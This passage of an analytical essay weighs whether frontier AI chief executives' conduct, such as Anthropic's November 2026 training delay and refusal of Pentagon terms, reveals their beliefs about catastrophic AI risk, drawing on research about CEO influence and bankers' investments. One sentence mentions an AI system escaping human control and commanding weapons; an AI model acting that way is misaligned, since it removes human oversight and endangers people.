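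Chief executives differ in how many options they notice and how well they can persuade others to accept them, so two chief executives with the same board and investors may have different amounts of discretion. If a defender says that a chief executive had no alternative, a critic can reply that someone more persuasive might have had one.

Frontier AI firms probably give their chief executives more discretion than most firms do. *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) cites a 1972 study in which chief executives made more difference in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones.

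### Managers who change firms

A company that changes course under a new chief executive might have changed course anyway. To separate the manager's effect from the company's, Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They first built a statistical model that accounted for the company, the year and factors such as size and cash flow, then measured how much more of the variation in company policy it explained when they added the managers' identities.

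The share explained rose from 25 to 36 percent for the number of acquisitions a company made and from 78 to 83 percent for research spending. The average gain across policies was a little over four percentage points. Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. If a manager's first company had made one more acquisition a year than the model predicted, the second typically made about half an acquisition more than predicted. That pattern did not appear at the second company in the three years before the manager arrived.

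Bertrand and Schoar do not claim that the managers caused these differences, because companies do not hire at random. A board that has already decided to expand may look for someone who likes buying companies. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as death or illness. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but unusually sharply after others, when the board may have wanted a new direction.

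Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) report a more damaging test in *Revisiting managerial “style”*. They tried to repeat the 2003 study and mostly got weaker results. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, and the managers seemed to matter about as much as in the real data. Much of the original finding may therefore be a product of the method.

Whether leaders change companies or boards pick leaders who suit their plans matters less when the goal is to infer a leader's beliefs. If boards that want to race appoint unworried chief executives, racing is evidence that a chief executive is unworried, even if that person never influences a decision. This does not apply to founders, because no board chose them.

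Studies of this kind also cannot separate Amodei's or Zuckerberg's effect from that of his company, because each has led only one company and neither company has had another chief executive.

### Profits and luck

Much of the research on chief executives' influence looks at profits. Quigley and Hambrick studied 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. They adjusted for the average effects of the year, the industry and the company, then credited the chief executive with any remaining difference in performance that lasted through their time in charge. By this method, chief executives accounted for 7.8 percent of the variation in return on assets (profit divided by assets) in 1950–1969 and 15.7 percent in 1990–2009. By a second method, their share rose from 13.8 to 22.9 percent.

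The management scholar Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that chance could produce most of such an effect. He measured an effect of 17.7 percent using companies' real profits. When he replaced those profits with random numbers, the same method still produced an effect of 13.3 percent. Chance can have this effect because most chief executives serve for only a few years, and random profits over a few years will make some of them look better than others. Fitza concluded that only 3.9 to 5.0 percent was clearly more than luck.

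Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 1,399 companies, 3,627 chief executives and 20,348 yearly results. The false effect arises because giving every chief executive an average, in a model that already has one for each company, adds 2,228 adjustable numbers. With random data, each of these explains about one 20,348th of the variation, so together they explain 11 percent, which is what Quigley and Graffin found.

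A standard correction for the number of parameters removed the effect from the random data and left an effect of 13 percent in the real data. With the researchers' preferred method, the effect was 0.1 percent in the random data and about 22 percent in the real data. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the effect is still mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. The correction works well for luck that changes every year, but a hit product can raise profits for several years, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a good chief executive.

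### Social policy and politics

Luck is less of a problem in studies of what companies choose to do. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) examined corporate social responsibility, which is what companies do for employees, communities or the environment beyond what the law requires. They found that differences between the 1,199 chief executives in their sample accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in independent ratings of 819 American companies between 1993 and 2015.

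That estimate depends heavily on the method. It was calculated by comparing each chief executive with the conditions they inherited, so it may include later changes that had other causes. Bertrand and Schoar's approach gave only 6.8 percent on the same ratings, although it could use just the 48 chief executives who had changed companies. Two other common methods gave 12.7 and 22.3 percent.

Wernicke and colleagues also compared industries that give leaders a lot of discretion with industries that give them little. Chief executives accounted for 32.7 percent of the variation in the first group and 27.0 percent in the second. Hambrick and Finkelstein would expect a difference in this direction, but it is small. Its small size helps the critics, because it suggests that chief executives keep much of their influence over voluntary policies even in fairly constrained industries. However, a company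 can usually adopt a voluntary policy such as funding a local charity without worrying that a competitor will overtake it.

These results show that the chief executive's identity matters, but not that their beliefs do. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2012), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to go Green?*, come closer to measuring beliefs by using political donations. For the 3,000 largest listed American companies from 2003 to 2009, they looked up which party each chief executive had given money to, expecting Democrats to favour social responsibility more than Republicans. Companies led by Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on social responsibility, after allowing for industry, home state and other characteristics of the company and its leader.

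Di Giuli and Kostovetsky checked whether responsible companies attract Democrats, and found little evidence that such companies were more likely to hire one from outside. They also used the politics of the state where a company's founder went to college, which probably has little direct effect on the company decades later, and political leanings still predicted social policy. But their test covered the company's whole political environment, so it does not isolate the chief executive's influence.

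The staff's politics may also be part of the explanation. *Red, blue, and purple firms* (2017) linked social responsibility to the politics of whole organisations, and the link was stronger where the chief executive had been at the company a long time. According to an LSE blog post, the study measured those politics by matching 15 years of political donors to the Fortune 500 companies that employed them. A Democratic chief executive often has Democratic colleagues, so a policy that seems to reflect the leader's values may partly reflect the staff's.

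An observer could also use Di Giuli and Kostovetsky's result to guess a chief executive's politics from the company's conduct. Suppose half of all chief executives are Democrats and scores follow a normal distribution. If a company scores one standard deviation above average, the likelihood ratio is about 1.16, and the probability that its chief executive is a Democrat rises from 50 to 54 percent. Accounting for the company's industry and location would make the guess slightly more accurate. Even so, the evidence is about as weak as that from a scheduled training run at a heavily constrained company.

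### What an average implies about one decision

The figure of 30 percent describes how much of the variation among many companies over many years is associated with differences between their leaders. It does not mean that a chief executive is behind three in ten of a company's decisions. A chief executive might have made one particular decision alone and had no say in another.

The 30 percent also covers everything about a leader, including skill, ambition, contacts and experience. If beliefs about catastrophe made up a tenth of it, they would account for 3 percent of the variation in conduct, a correlation of about 0.17. The share could be larger for decisions about AI safety, but nobody has measured it.

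Small differences between leaders may lead to large differences in conduct. Dessein and Santos's *Managerial Style and Attention* presents a theoretical model in which managers have limited attention and, in a complex environment, use it in ways that magnify small differences in their expertise. One chief executive might build a much larger safety team than another who puts the same probability on a catastrophe, because the first trained as a researcher and understands safety work better.

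Defenders can misuse these averages too, by treating a small effect as proof that leaders have no power. The effect can also be small because leaders all use their power in the same way. If every chief executive trains new models on schedule, there is no variation to attribute to individual leaders, so the measured effect is zero even though each of them might have been able to stop.

### Constraints that leaders chose

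Even if a constraint binds a company today, somebody agreed to it earlier. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021. They decided what its charter would say and whose money to take, and later signed its computing contracts. A critic can accept that Anthropic now has to earn enough from its models to pay its bills and still argue that Amodei freely chose to put it in that position.

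Founders can choose how their companies are governed. Gioino quotes Jesse Fried as saying of Anthropic's founders, "They could have chosen whatever structure they wanted." She also reports that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati gave their own companies no equivalent of the Trust. Fried thinks OpenAI was different because its founders freely chose only the original nonprofit. In his view, once OpenAI needed outside money, each later arrangement was the best that people could manage given what they already had.

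If a leader's earlier choice created the constraint, an observer can still learn about the leader's beliefs from that choice. Suppose a leader with high credence in catastrophe would sign a large computing contract with probability 0.5, and a leader with low credence would sign with probability 0.9. An observer who initially considered the two equally likely would, after seeing the leader sign, lower the probability of high credence from 50 to 36 percent. If the contract then forces the company to train ten models, those models add no further evidence, and a critic who also counts them against the leader is counting the same decision repeatedly.

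The defender's main reply is that a contract reflects what the leader believed when signing it. If there is a 20 percent chance that the leader has since changed their mind, in either direction, the 36 percent rises to 41 percent. Conditions also change. OpenAI's founders expected in 2015 to rely on donations, but by 2019 they had created a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the computing they wanted. Anthropic's founders could hardly have known in 2021 that the government would use export controls to take their newest models off the market.

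This reply works better for old decisions than for recent ones. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and took another $10 billion from Google that spring, more than six months after Amodei publicly gave his 25 percent estimate. Amodei made these choices knowing most of what he knows now about the risks and the competition, so he cannot easily attribute them to an earlier state of mind.

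He could still say that he made those choices because he was worried. Someone who thinks a careful company must stay at the frontier will need a lot of money and computing power, and will accept the obligations that come with them. In that case premise 2 is true, since he could have refused, but premise 3 is false, since a worried leader would have signed too. Showing that he freely chose a constraint therefore doesn't show that he wasn't worried.

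Constraints can also change what a leader believes. Psychologists have found that people who agree to argue for a position sometimes move towards it, especially if they feel they had a choice. A leader who has promised investors rapid growth has a strong motive to decide that it is safe. If this happens often, a company's conduct could be a fair guide to its leader's beliefs even when its contracts fully determine that conduct. Amodei's fairly steady public estimates are some evidence that his beliefs have not shifted in this way, unless he now privately believes something different.

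### The option of resigning

A board can force a company to train a model, but it cannot force the chief executive to stay and oversee the work. Fiduciary duty does not forbid resignation, and a founder who leaves would normally keep the shares they own outright. Premise 2 is therefore nearly always true of the decision to stay. A chief executive who has worked at a frontier firm for five years has chosen to stay, whatever the company's contracts require.

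The usual reply is that a less careful person would take over. If that is right, a worried leader might stay because they are worried, and premise 3 fails. But an unworried chief executive who enjoys the job would give the same reply, so hearing it should not change anyone's opinion much. The reply needs evidence about who would take over.

Those facts differ between companies. If Amodei resigned, Anthropic's board would choose his successor, and the Trust elects a majority of that board. He and several of his co-founders signed "Pacing the Frontier". His successor would not obviously be less careful, but might have less influence over governments and rivals. When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in 2023, the last person they appointed in his place was Emmett Shear, who had publicly said he wanted AI development to slow down. The chief executives of Meta and SpaceX would still control their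 companies through their shares if they gave up the title.

The worried leader in the earlier two-firm game put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if both firms raced and 5 percent if both slowed down. Suppose this leader is sure that a successor would add one percentage point to the danger. Resigning with a public warning would then be worthwhile only if it made a joint slowdown about 7 percentage points more likely. But if the leader sees only a 20 percent chance of such a successor and otherwise expects an equally careful one, 1.3 points would be enough. People who agree about the danger from AI could easily disagree about numbers like these.

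Leaders can strongly fear a catastrophe and still decide to stay. In this example, quitting changes their own chance of dying by about a percentage point, up or down, and they would have to give up a job they may love. Some people argue that worried leaders would quit because a catastrophe would kill them and their families too, but that is a strong motive only if quitting would make them much safer.

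A leader can also speak out without resigning. Amodei has done so repeatedly, so it makes little sense to treat silence as evidence in his case. Resigning does let people speak more freely. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider how it affected the company. A serving chief executive cannot say everything Hinton can, because lawyers, customers and investors have reason to object.

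Amodei resigned from a senior research post at OpenAI in 2020, partly because he and several colleagues disagreed with the company's direction, and they founded Anthropic. Admirers can cite this as proof that he leaves when he thinks a company is going wrong, while critics can respond that his departure added another frontier AI firm to the race.

A chief executive's decision to stay is probably weak evidence that they think the risk is low. If a worried leader would stay with probability 0.7 and an unworried one with probability 0.95, learning that a leader stayed lowers the probability that they are worried from 50 to 42 percent. The 0.7 is only a guess, and critics who think hardly any sincerely frightened person could do the job would choose a much lower number.

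### What founder control removes

Founders who control their companies seem to have the fewest excuses, because investors cannot replace them for slowing down. Zuckerberg has this control, and Anthropic's co-founders have held it jointly since November 2026.

Meta's history shows how much power such votes can give a chief executive. In 2022 its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked its heavy spending on virtual reality. Zuckerberg kept spending, when a chief executive without his votes might have lost the job. He still responded to some of the pressure, laying off 11,000 employees that November to cut costs.

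Voting control protects a founder from stockholders, but the company must still pay its suppliers, keep its researchers and compete with rivals that may release better models.

| Source of pressure | Meta (Zuckerberg) | Anthropic (Amodei) |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Cannot outvote him | Cannot outvote the co-founders on most matters since November 2026 |
| Directors | He can replace them | The Trust elects four of seven, who can dismiss him |
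| Rivals | Strong competition, but advertising brings in most of the revenue | Strong competition, and AI models are the whole business |
| Staff | Researchers can leave | Researchers can leave |
| Suppliers | Owns many of its data centres | Relies heavily on rented computers, with large fixed payments |

Zuckerberg has more freedom than Amodei in most of these respects. He could stop training frontier models tomorrow, and Meta would still be one of the most profitable companies in the world. Meta's conduct is therefore better evidence of his beliefs than Anthropic's is of Amodei's. In his case, the conduct also matches his statements, since he has publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

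The founders' share makes less difference at Anthropic than it might seem. If investors, rivals and staff each independently have a 40 percent chance of forcing a company to train its next model on schedule, the chance that at least one of them will is 78 percent. Without pressure from investors, it is still 64 percent. In the earlier example of a chief executive deciding whether to train, a scheduled run without investor pressure would lower the probability of high credence to 43 percent instead of 46.

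The special share also belongs to the founders as a group, and Amodei cannot vote it alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relayed a report that he owned only about 2 percent of the company, one of the smallest stakes for a founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. The seven co-founders own roughly equal amounts. An outsider who sees how the founders use the special share therefore learns more about the group than about Amodei.

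But the way Anthropic got this share supports the critics in one respect. The founders wanted more protection from investors in a newly listed company than their small stakes would have given them, and they got it within months. When leaders say that a constraint leaves them no choice, it is therefore reasonable to ask whether they have tried to remove it. Anthropic's founders could not, however, have removed a competitor in the same way.

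### Responsibility and evidence

Much of the argument about chosen constraints is about blame. We hold a drunk driver responsible for hitting someone even if they were unable to brake in time, because they chose to drink and then to drive. Philosophers call this "tracing": responsibility for an act is traced back to an earlier moment when the person was in control. It usually requires that the person could have foreseen roughly what would happen.

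Under tracing, Amodei can be fully answerable for a training run that Anthropic's contracts forced on him, because he signed the contracts and could foresee that they would require the company to keep growing. But the run may reveal almost nothing about what he believed when it happened. It does not show that he thinks AI is safe, just as the collision does not show that the driver wanted to hurt anyone.

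An act can also reveal a person's beliefs without being blameworthy. If a chief executive privately told a friend that they expected a catastrophe, we would learn a lot about their beliefs but have no reason to blame them for saying so.

People reject good arguments when they confuse what a leader believes with whether the leader has acted well. When a defender says that competition makes a company's conduct poor evidence of its leader's beliefs, a critic may hear an excuse for the conduct and reply that the leader chose to compete. That may be a good reason to blame the leader, but it isn't evidence of whether the leader is worried, because worried and unworried people might both have chosen to compete. A defender makes the opposite mistake by treating proof that Amodei is sincerely afraid as a reason to think he has acted well.

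Sincere fear may make a chief executive's conduct more blameworthy. Criminal law in many countries distinguishes between recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and negligence, which means failing to notice one that a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness is normally more serious. If building frontier AI is an unjustified risk, a chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent is more like the reckless person, and one who sincerely puts it near zero is at most negligent. Häggström makes a similar criticism, condemning the leaders for going ahead when he believes they know the danger. A critic who insists that they cannot believe their own warnings is in effect accusing them of something less serious.

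## Acts that say more about the person than about the company

To judge whether a leader is reckless or merely negligent, we need evidence of what the leader believes. A scheduled training run at a constrained company provides very little. Four kinds of evidence are usually more informative, though each can also mislead: acts that go against the prevailing pressure, choices made when constraints were loose, differences between companies under the same pressure, and what leaders do with their own money or time.

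### How to test each kind of act

A leader acts against the prevailing pressure by doing something that investors, directors, staff or customers had reason to resent. An observer can test such an act by asking who stood to lose from it and what losses the leader expected at the time. The act misleads observers when the leader was also under pressure to do it that the public couldn't see. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 might have looked like defiance of its investors if nobody had reported the White House's request.

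A choice says more about a leader when the leader could have chosen differently and kept both the job and the company. One example is the size of the safety team at a company with plenty of cash. This evidence depends on whether the alternative was really open to the company. Caution may also require so little sacrifice that an unworried leader would choose it too, for the sake of reputation.

When two companies face the same rivals, laws and investors but behave differently, their leaders' beliefs may explain the difference, since the shared pressure cannot. This reasoning works only if the pressure really was the same. A company with a comfortable lead can wait more easily than one that is struggling, so it may be more cautious only because it is ahead.

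The board and investors have little say in a leader's personal acts, such as buying a house. The test for these acts is whether fearing a catastrophe would change which option was better for the leader. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. A person who feared a disaster would have more reason to prepare this way. But Altman was also thinking of engineered viruses and nuclear war, the supplies cost him very little, and they would hardly help against a superintelligent AI.

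### Bankers' own houses

After the 2008 crash, many people assumed that the bankers who turned risky mortgages into securities had known house prices would collapse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at what such bankers did with their own homes. Because a home is a large part of most families' wealth, a banker who expected a crash had good reason to sell, or at least not to buy more, whatever the bank paid bonuses for.

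The three economists took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace their property deals from 2000 to 2010. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in real estate. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably also earned more during the boom, and higher pay might lead anyone to buy a bigger house.

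Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least been slower than the analysts and lawyers to buy second homes and move to more expensive ones. They did neither. They increased their exposure to housing, especially in Southern California, where the boom was larger than in New York, and their properties performed significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers. When prices fell, they were quicker to sell the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last. On average, they do not seem to have foreseen the crash.

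Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) objected that people who certainly expected a crash also bought houses. John Paulson, who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, bought a Manhattan townhouse for nearly $15 million in 2004 and a house in Southampton for $12.8 million in 2006. Steve Eisman, another famous pessimist, paid nearly $7 million for an apartment eight months before the bank Lehman Brothers failed, and later sold it for just over $5 million.

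These examples show that a single purchase by a very rich person reveals little. Paulson could lose the whole value of a house and still profit enormously if he was right about the market. The examples are less damaging to the study because it compared how often hundreds of people bought and sold homes, and most of them were much less wealthy than Paulson. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers might have protected themselves by betting against housing stocks. They also acknowledge that the managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit) themselves, and might have doubted those borrowers' loans while thinking their own neighbourhoods were safe.

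### Chief executives' options and shares

Other researchers have used similar methods to study chief executives. A stock option lets an executive buy the company's shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share price has risen well above the fixed price, the executive can exercise the option, sell the shares and keep the difference. A cautious chief executive would normally do this early and invest the money elsewhere, because their pay and reputation already depend on the company.

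Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, studied the leaders of 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. They classified chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to the company. In one version of the measure, these were executives who still held very profitable options in the year the options expired. At overconfident leaders' firms, investment depended more heavily on how much cash the business produced. Malmendier and Tate's explanation is that these leaders think highly of their own projects and believe investors undervalue the shares, so they spend freely when the company has cash but hold back when they would have to sell shares to raise it.

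If this explanation is right, a chief executive's choice about personal money predicted how the company used its money, so at least some of the leader's beliefs affected corporate conduct. But a chief executive may hold on to stock options for other reasons. Waiting to exercise them postpones a tax bill, and some people like risk. The leader might also know good news that investors don't. In related work on mergers, Malmendier and Tate (2004) found that chief executives who held on to their options did not profit from doing so, which counts against the idea that they had useful inside information.

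The financial crisis led to a dispute over what could be inferred from bank leaders' shareholdings. In 2011 the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz published a study of about 95 American banks. On average, a chief executive's shares and options in 2006 were worth more than eight times a year's pay. The chief executives did not cut their holdings before the crisis and lost an average of about $30 million each. Fahlenbrach and Stulz inferred that these leaders had not knowingly taken risks that were bad for stockholders, because they would have lost money themselves.

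A year earlier, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann had studied the five highest-paid executives at each of two failed banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the Bear Stearns group took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman group about $1 billion. These executives lost a great deal in the collapse but still came out far ahead. They could therefore have profited from a strategy that eventually destroyed their banks.

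Both sets of figures can be correct, because leaders can sell shares every year and still have a fortune invested when the crash comes. The steady sales show that they had a reason to gamble. They are weak evidence that the leaders expected to lose, because an optimistic executive who is paid mostly in shares will also sell some. A sudden increase in selling shortly before the crisis would have been much better evidence. Even that can be hard to interpret, and Cheng and colleagues chose to study homes partly because loyalty can stop people from selling their employer's shares.

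### Why an AI leader's money reveals less

Selling shares can reveal that someone expects a market crash, because cash will still be useful afterwards. Human extinction would make both cash and shares worthless. Suppose a chief executive with $1 billion of company shares thinks there is a 25 percent chance of extinction within ten years. Selling makes no difference if humanity goes extinct, so the decision depends only on how the executive expects the shares to do if people survive. Another executive with the same expectations for the shares but no worry about extinction would make the same choice.

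The timing of spending and gifts could be more informative, because a leader who expects a catastrophe within ten years has less reason to save for later. According to Lichtenberg, each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledge weakens the suggestion that they build AI mainly to become rich, but it doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Giving most of that equity to AI safety research now would be better evidence of concern about extinction than planning to give it to hospitals in 2050.

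How leaders have spent their time may also be more informative than their investments. Amodei points out that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he had a company of his own to promote. That year he and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on preventing AI accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. This makes it less likely that he invented his concern about safety to advertise Anthropic. But he and his colleagues deliberately focused on practical problems and avoided extreme scenarios, so the paper is weaker evidence that he feared human extinction.

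### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

The training delay that Amodei disclosed on 30 November was one of several measures. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers, and their new assignments have no end date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

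Each measure has a cost, but an unworried leader might also have had a reason to adopt it.

| Measure | What Anthropic gives up | Why an unworried leader might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Some of its lead over rivals | To stop thieves from copying a valuable model |
| Moves more than 100 further staff to safety and security | Scarce researchers' work on new models | Better security and safeguards help sell models |
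| Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Two weeks of its best research tool | To support a rule that would also slow its rivals |
| Pauses general release of new frontier models | Sales | To avoid lawsuits or another government order |

The staff moves seem the most informative of these. A company can resume training in January, but it cannot quickly recover months of work by experienced researchers. The 14-day wait is probably the least informative, because Anthropic calls it an experiment and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes the law should require.

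Amodei's company, Anthropic, had recently faced a good deal of pressure to be more careful, which makes it less clear that the announcement was an act against pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. A leader worried only about recruitment and reputation would have had some reason to respond.

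Investors may not have objected much either. The shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise made Amodei, who owns shares, richer that day. This makes it harder to argue that he was defying the stock market, though it does not prove that he expected the rise when Anthropic decided to delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news may have moved the price.

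Public stockholders cannot outvote the co-founders on most matters, and the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October names Daniela Amodei as chair of the board. If the company decided on the delay after the listing, the founders had little to fear from stockholders, so the delay is better evidence of what they wanted, though not of how much they were willing to lose for it. But Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided", and training was due to start in November, so Anthropic may have made the decision before the founders had this protection.

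Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had merely finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose such a deception after such a public statement. This reply seems plausible, particularly because Amodei says outside evaluators now work inside the company.

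### Whether six weeks is a long time

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He can also cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

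But Anthropic did not stop its research. Lifland reports a median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

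*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. This estimate does not independently support Lifland's, since both depend on the same assumptions about how AI progress speeds up. Both estimated delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

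These forecasts matter because an unworried leader who wanted a reputation for caution would look for a measure that sounded serious and changed little. If the delay barely slows dangerous capabilities, it probably doesn't reduce Anthropic's technical lead much either. A defender who stresses how much Anthropic gave up therefore has to explain why the forecast of 2 to 3 days is too low, or point to other losses, such as a later product launch. But Amodei acted on his own forecast, which may have been quite different, and a worried leader who overestimated the value of a six-week delay would have made the same announcement.

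Critics who find the measures inadequate have not shown that Amodei is unworried. Häggström and Lifland both think the danger calls for much more, but that is their view of what a worried person should do. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Someone who believed this could put the present danger at 25 percent and still see steady improvements in security and training as the correct response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this approach relies far too much on operational excellence. If he is right, Amodei has misjudged how to prevent a catastrophe, but he could still fear one.

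Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives a different reason for suspicion. Commenting on Amodei's September essay, he noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. The leading company would benefit if everyone else had to slow down, which could explain why Amodei asked for rules. It explains the November delay less well, because a leader that slows down alone gives competitors a chance to catch up. However, not all competitors were moving at full speed. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that safety problems had delayed OpenAI by about as long that autumn.

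The delay may also have been part of a plan. The day before the announcement, CA23 inferred from the company's behaviour, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), that it meant to race to the most capable AI it could control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then finish development. If so, the delay would be evidence that Amodei had long been worried, not that he had recently become more frightened, because the plan makes little sense for someone who thinks alignment failures are harmless.

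Suppose an observer thinks a worried leader would have made an announcement like this with probability 0.5 and an unworried one with probability 0.2. These numbers are guesses, but they give a ratio of 2.5, which is much closer to the ratio when something else can force a delay than to the 14 to 1 for a free choice. The announcement would then raise the probability that the leader's credence is high from 50 to 71 percent. Whatever led Anthropic to adopt one of the four measures, whether fear or public relations, probably led it to adopt the others, so it would be a mistake to apply the ratio to each one separately and arrive at 98 percent.

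What Anthropic does in January may be better evidence. If a rival released a much stronger model and Anthropic still extended the delay, it would much more clearly be waiting despite competitive pressure. If Anthropic starts training on time, we will learn less, because a worried leader might reasonably be satisfied with the improvements.

### The refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic more clearly acted against pressure in its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's technology across the federal government, and that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

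Anthropic told investors that the dispute over its refusal could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

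The refusal also had benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store soon after the ban, and many AI researchers admired the decision. But Amodei could not easily have predicted that these benefits would outweigh a conflict with the federal government, so he probably expected a real loss.

A comparison with OpenAI may also be less useful than it first seems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, but Altman said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons. The companies may have differed less over what to forbid than over what wording to accept and how far to trust the government to keep to it.

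The refusal, however much it hurt the company, is little evidence of Amodei's credence in catastrophe, because people oppose mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for many other reasons. A leader who thought extinction impossible might still care about civil liberties, or doubt that current models are reliable enough to choose targets. The refusal does have some connection to catastrophic risk, since an AI system that escaped human control would be more dangerous if it already controlled weapons. But if a worried leader would have refused with probability 0.5 and an unworried one with probability 0.4, the refusal raises the probability that Amodei is worried only from 50 to 56 percent.

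The dispute is better evidence about premise 2. It shows that Anthropic's leaders could resist a very powerful customer and keep their jobs, so an observer might conclude that they have more freedom than it seemed. Suppose the observer now thinks constraints force a company to train on schedule 60 percent of the time, not 80 percent as in the earlier example. A scheduled training run then reduces the probability of high credence from 50 percent to 42 percent rather than 46 percent. Defenders who praise Amodei's courage against the Pentagon therefore make it slightly harder to excuse the training runs as forced.

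The adjustment should be small, because losing a customer and falling behind rivals are different problems. Anthropic could replace government revenue with sales to businesses, whereas a company that stopped training would eventually have worse models to sell to everyone. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. He adds that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious, so some of its apparent sacrifices may have been forced.

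### Private documents and sworn testimony

Private documents can reveal a belief without an inference from conduct. Lawsuits are a common way for them to become public. Musk's case against OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent him in May 2015, before the company existed. In it, Altman considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first.

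This email bears on premise 3. It suggests that Altman saw a reason to build AI even if it was dangerous, so his later decision to build it is weak evidence that he thought it safe. But he was writing to a man who feared both AI and Google's lead in it, and whose support he wanted, so he may have tailored the email to him even though it was private. The email is also more than eleven years old, and Altman's public statements have changed a great deal since.

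Greg Brockman's diary, which became public in the same case, was written for less of an audience. In one entry from 2017, he wondered what would get him to $1 billion. That is fairly good evidence that he thought about money, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how likely he thought a catastrophe was, since worried and unworried people can both want to be rich.

A document may also come from someone other than the person whose beliefs are in question. Cheng and colleagues note that lawsuits over the financial crisis uncovered emails in which bankers called mortgage securities garbage, but most came from people who worked on the securities and few from top executives. Even among people who worked on the securities, that view may not have been typical, since the average manager in the housing study was buying property. Similarly, an alarmed message from an Anthropic researcher would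 be weak evidence of what Amodei thinks.

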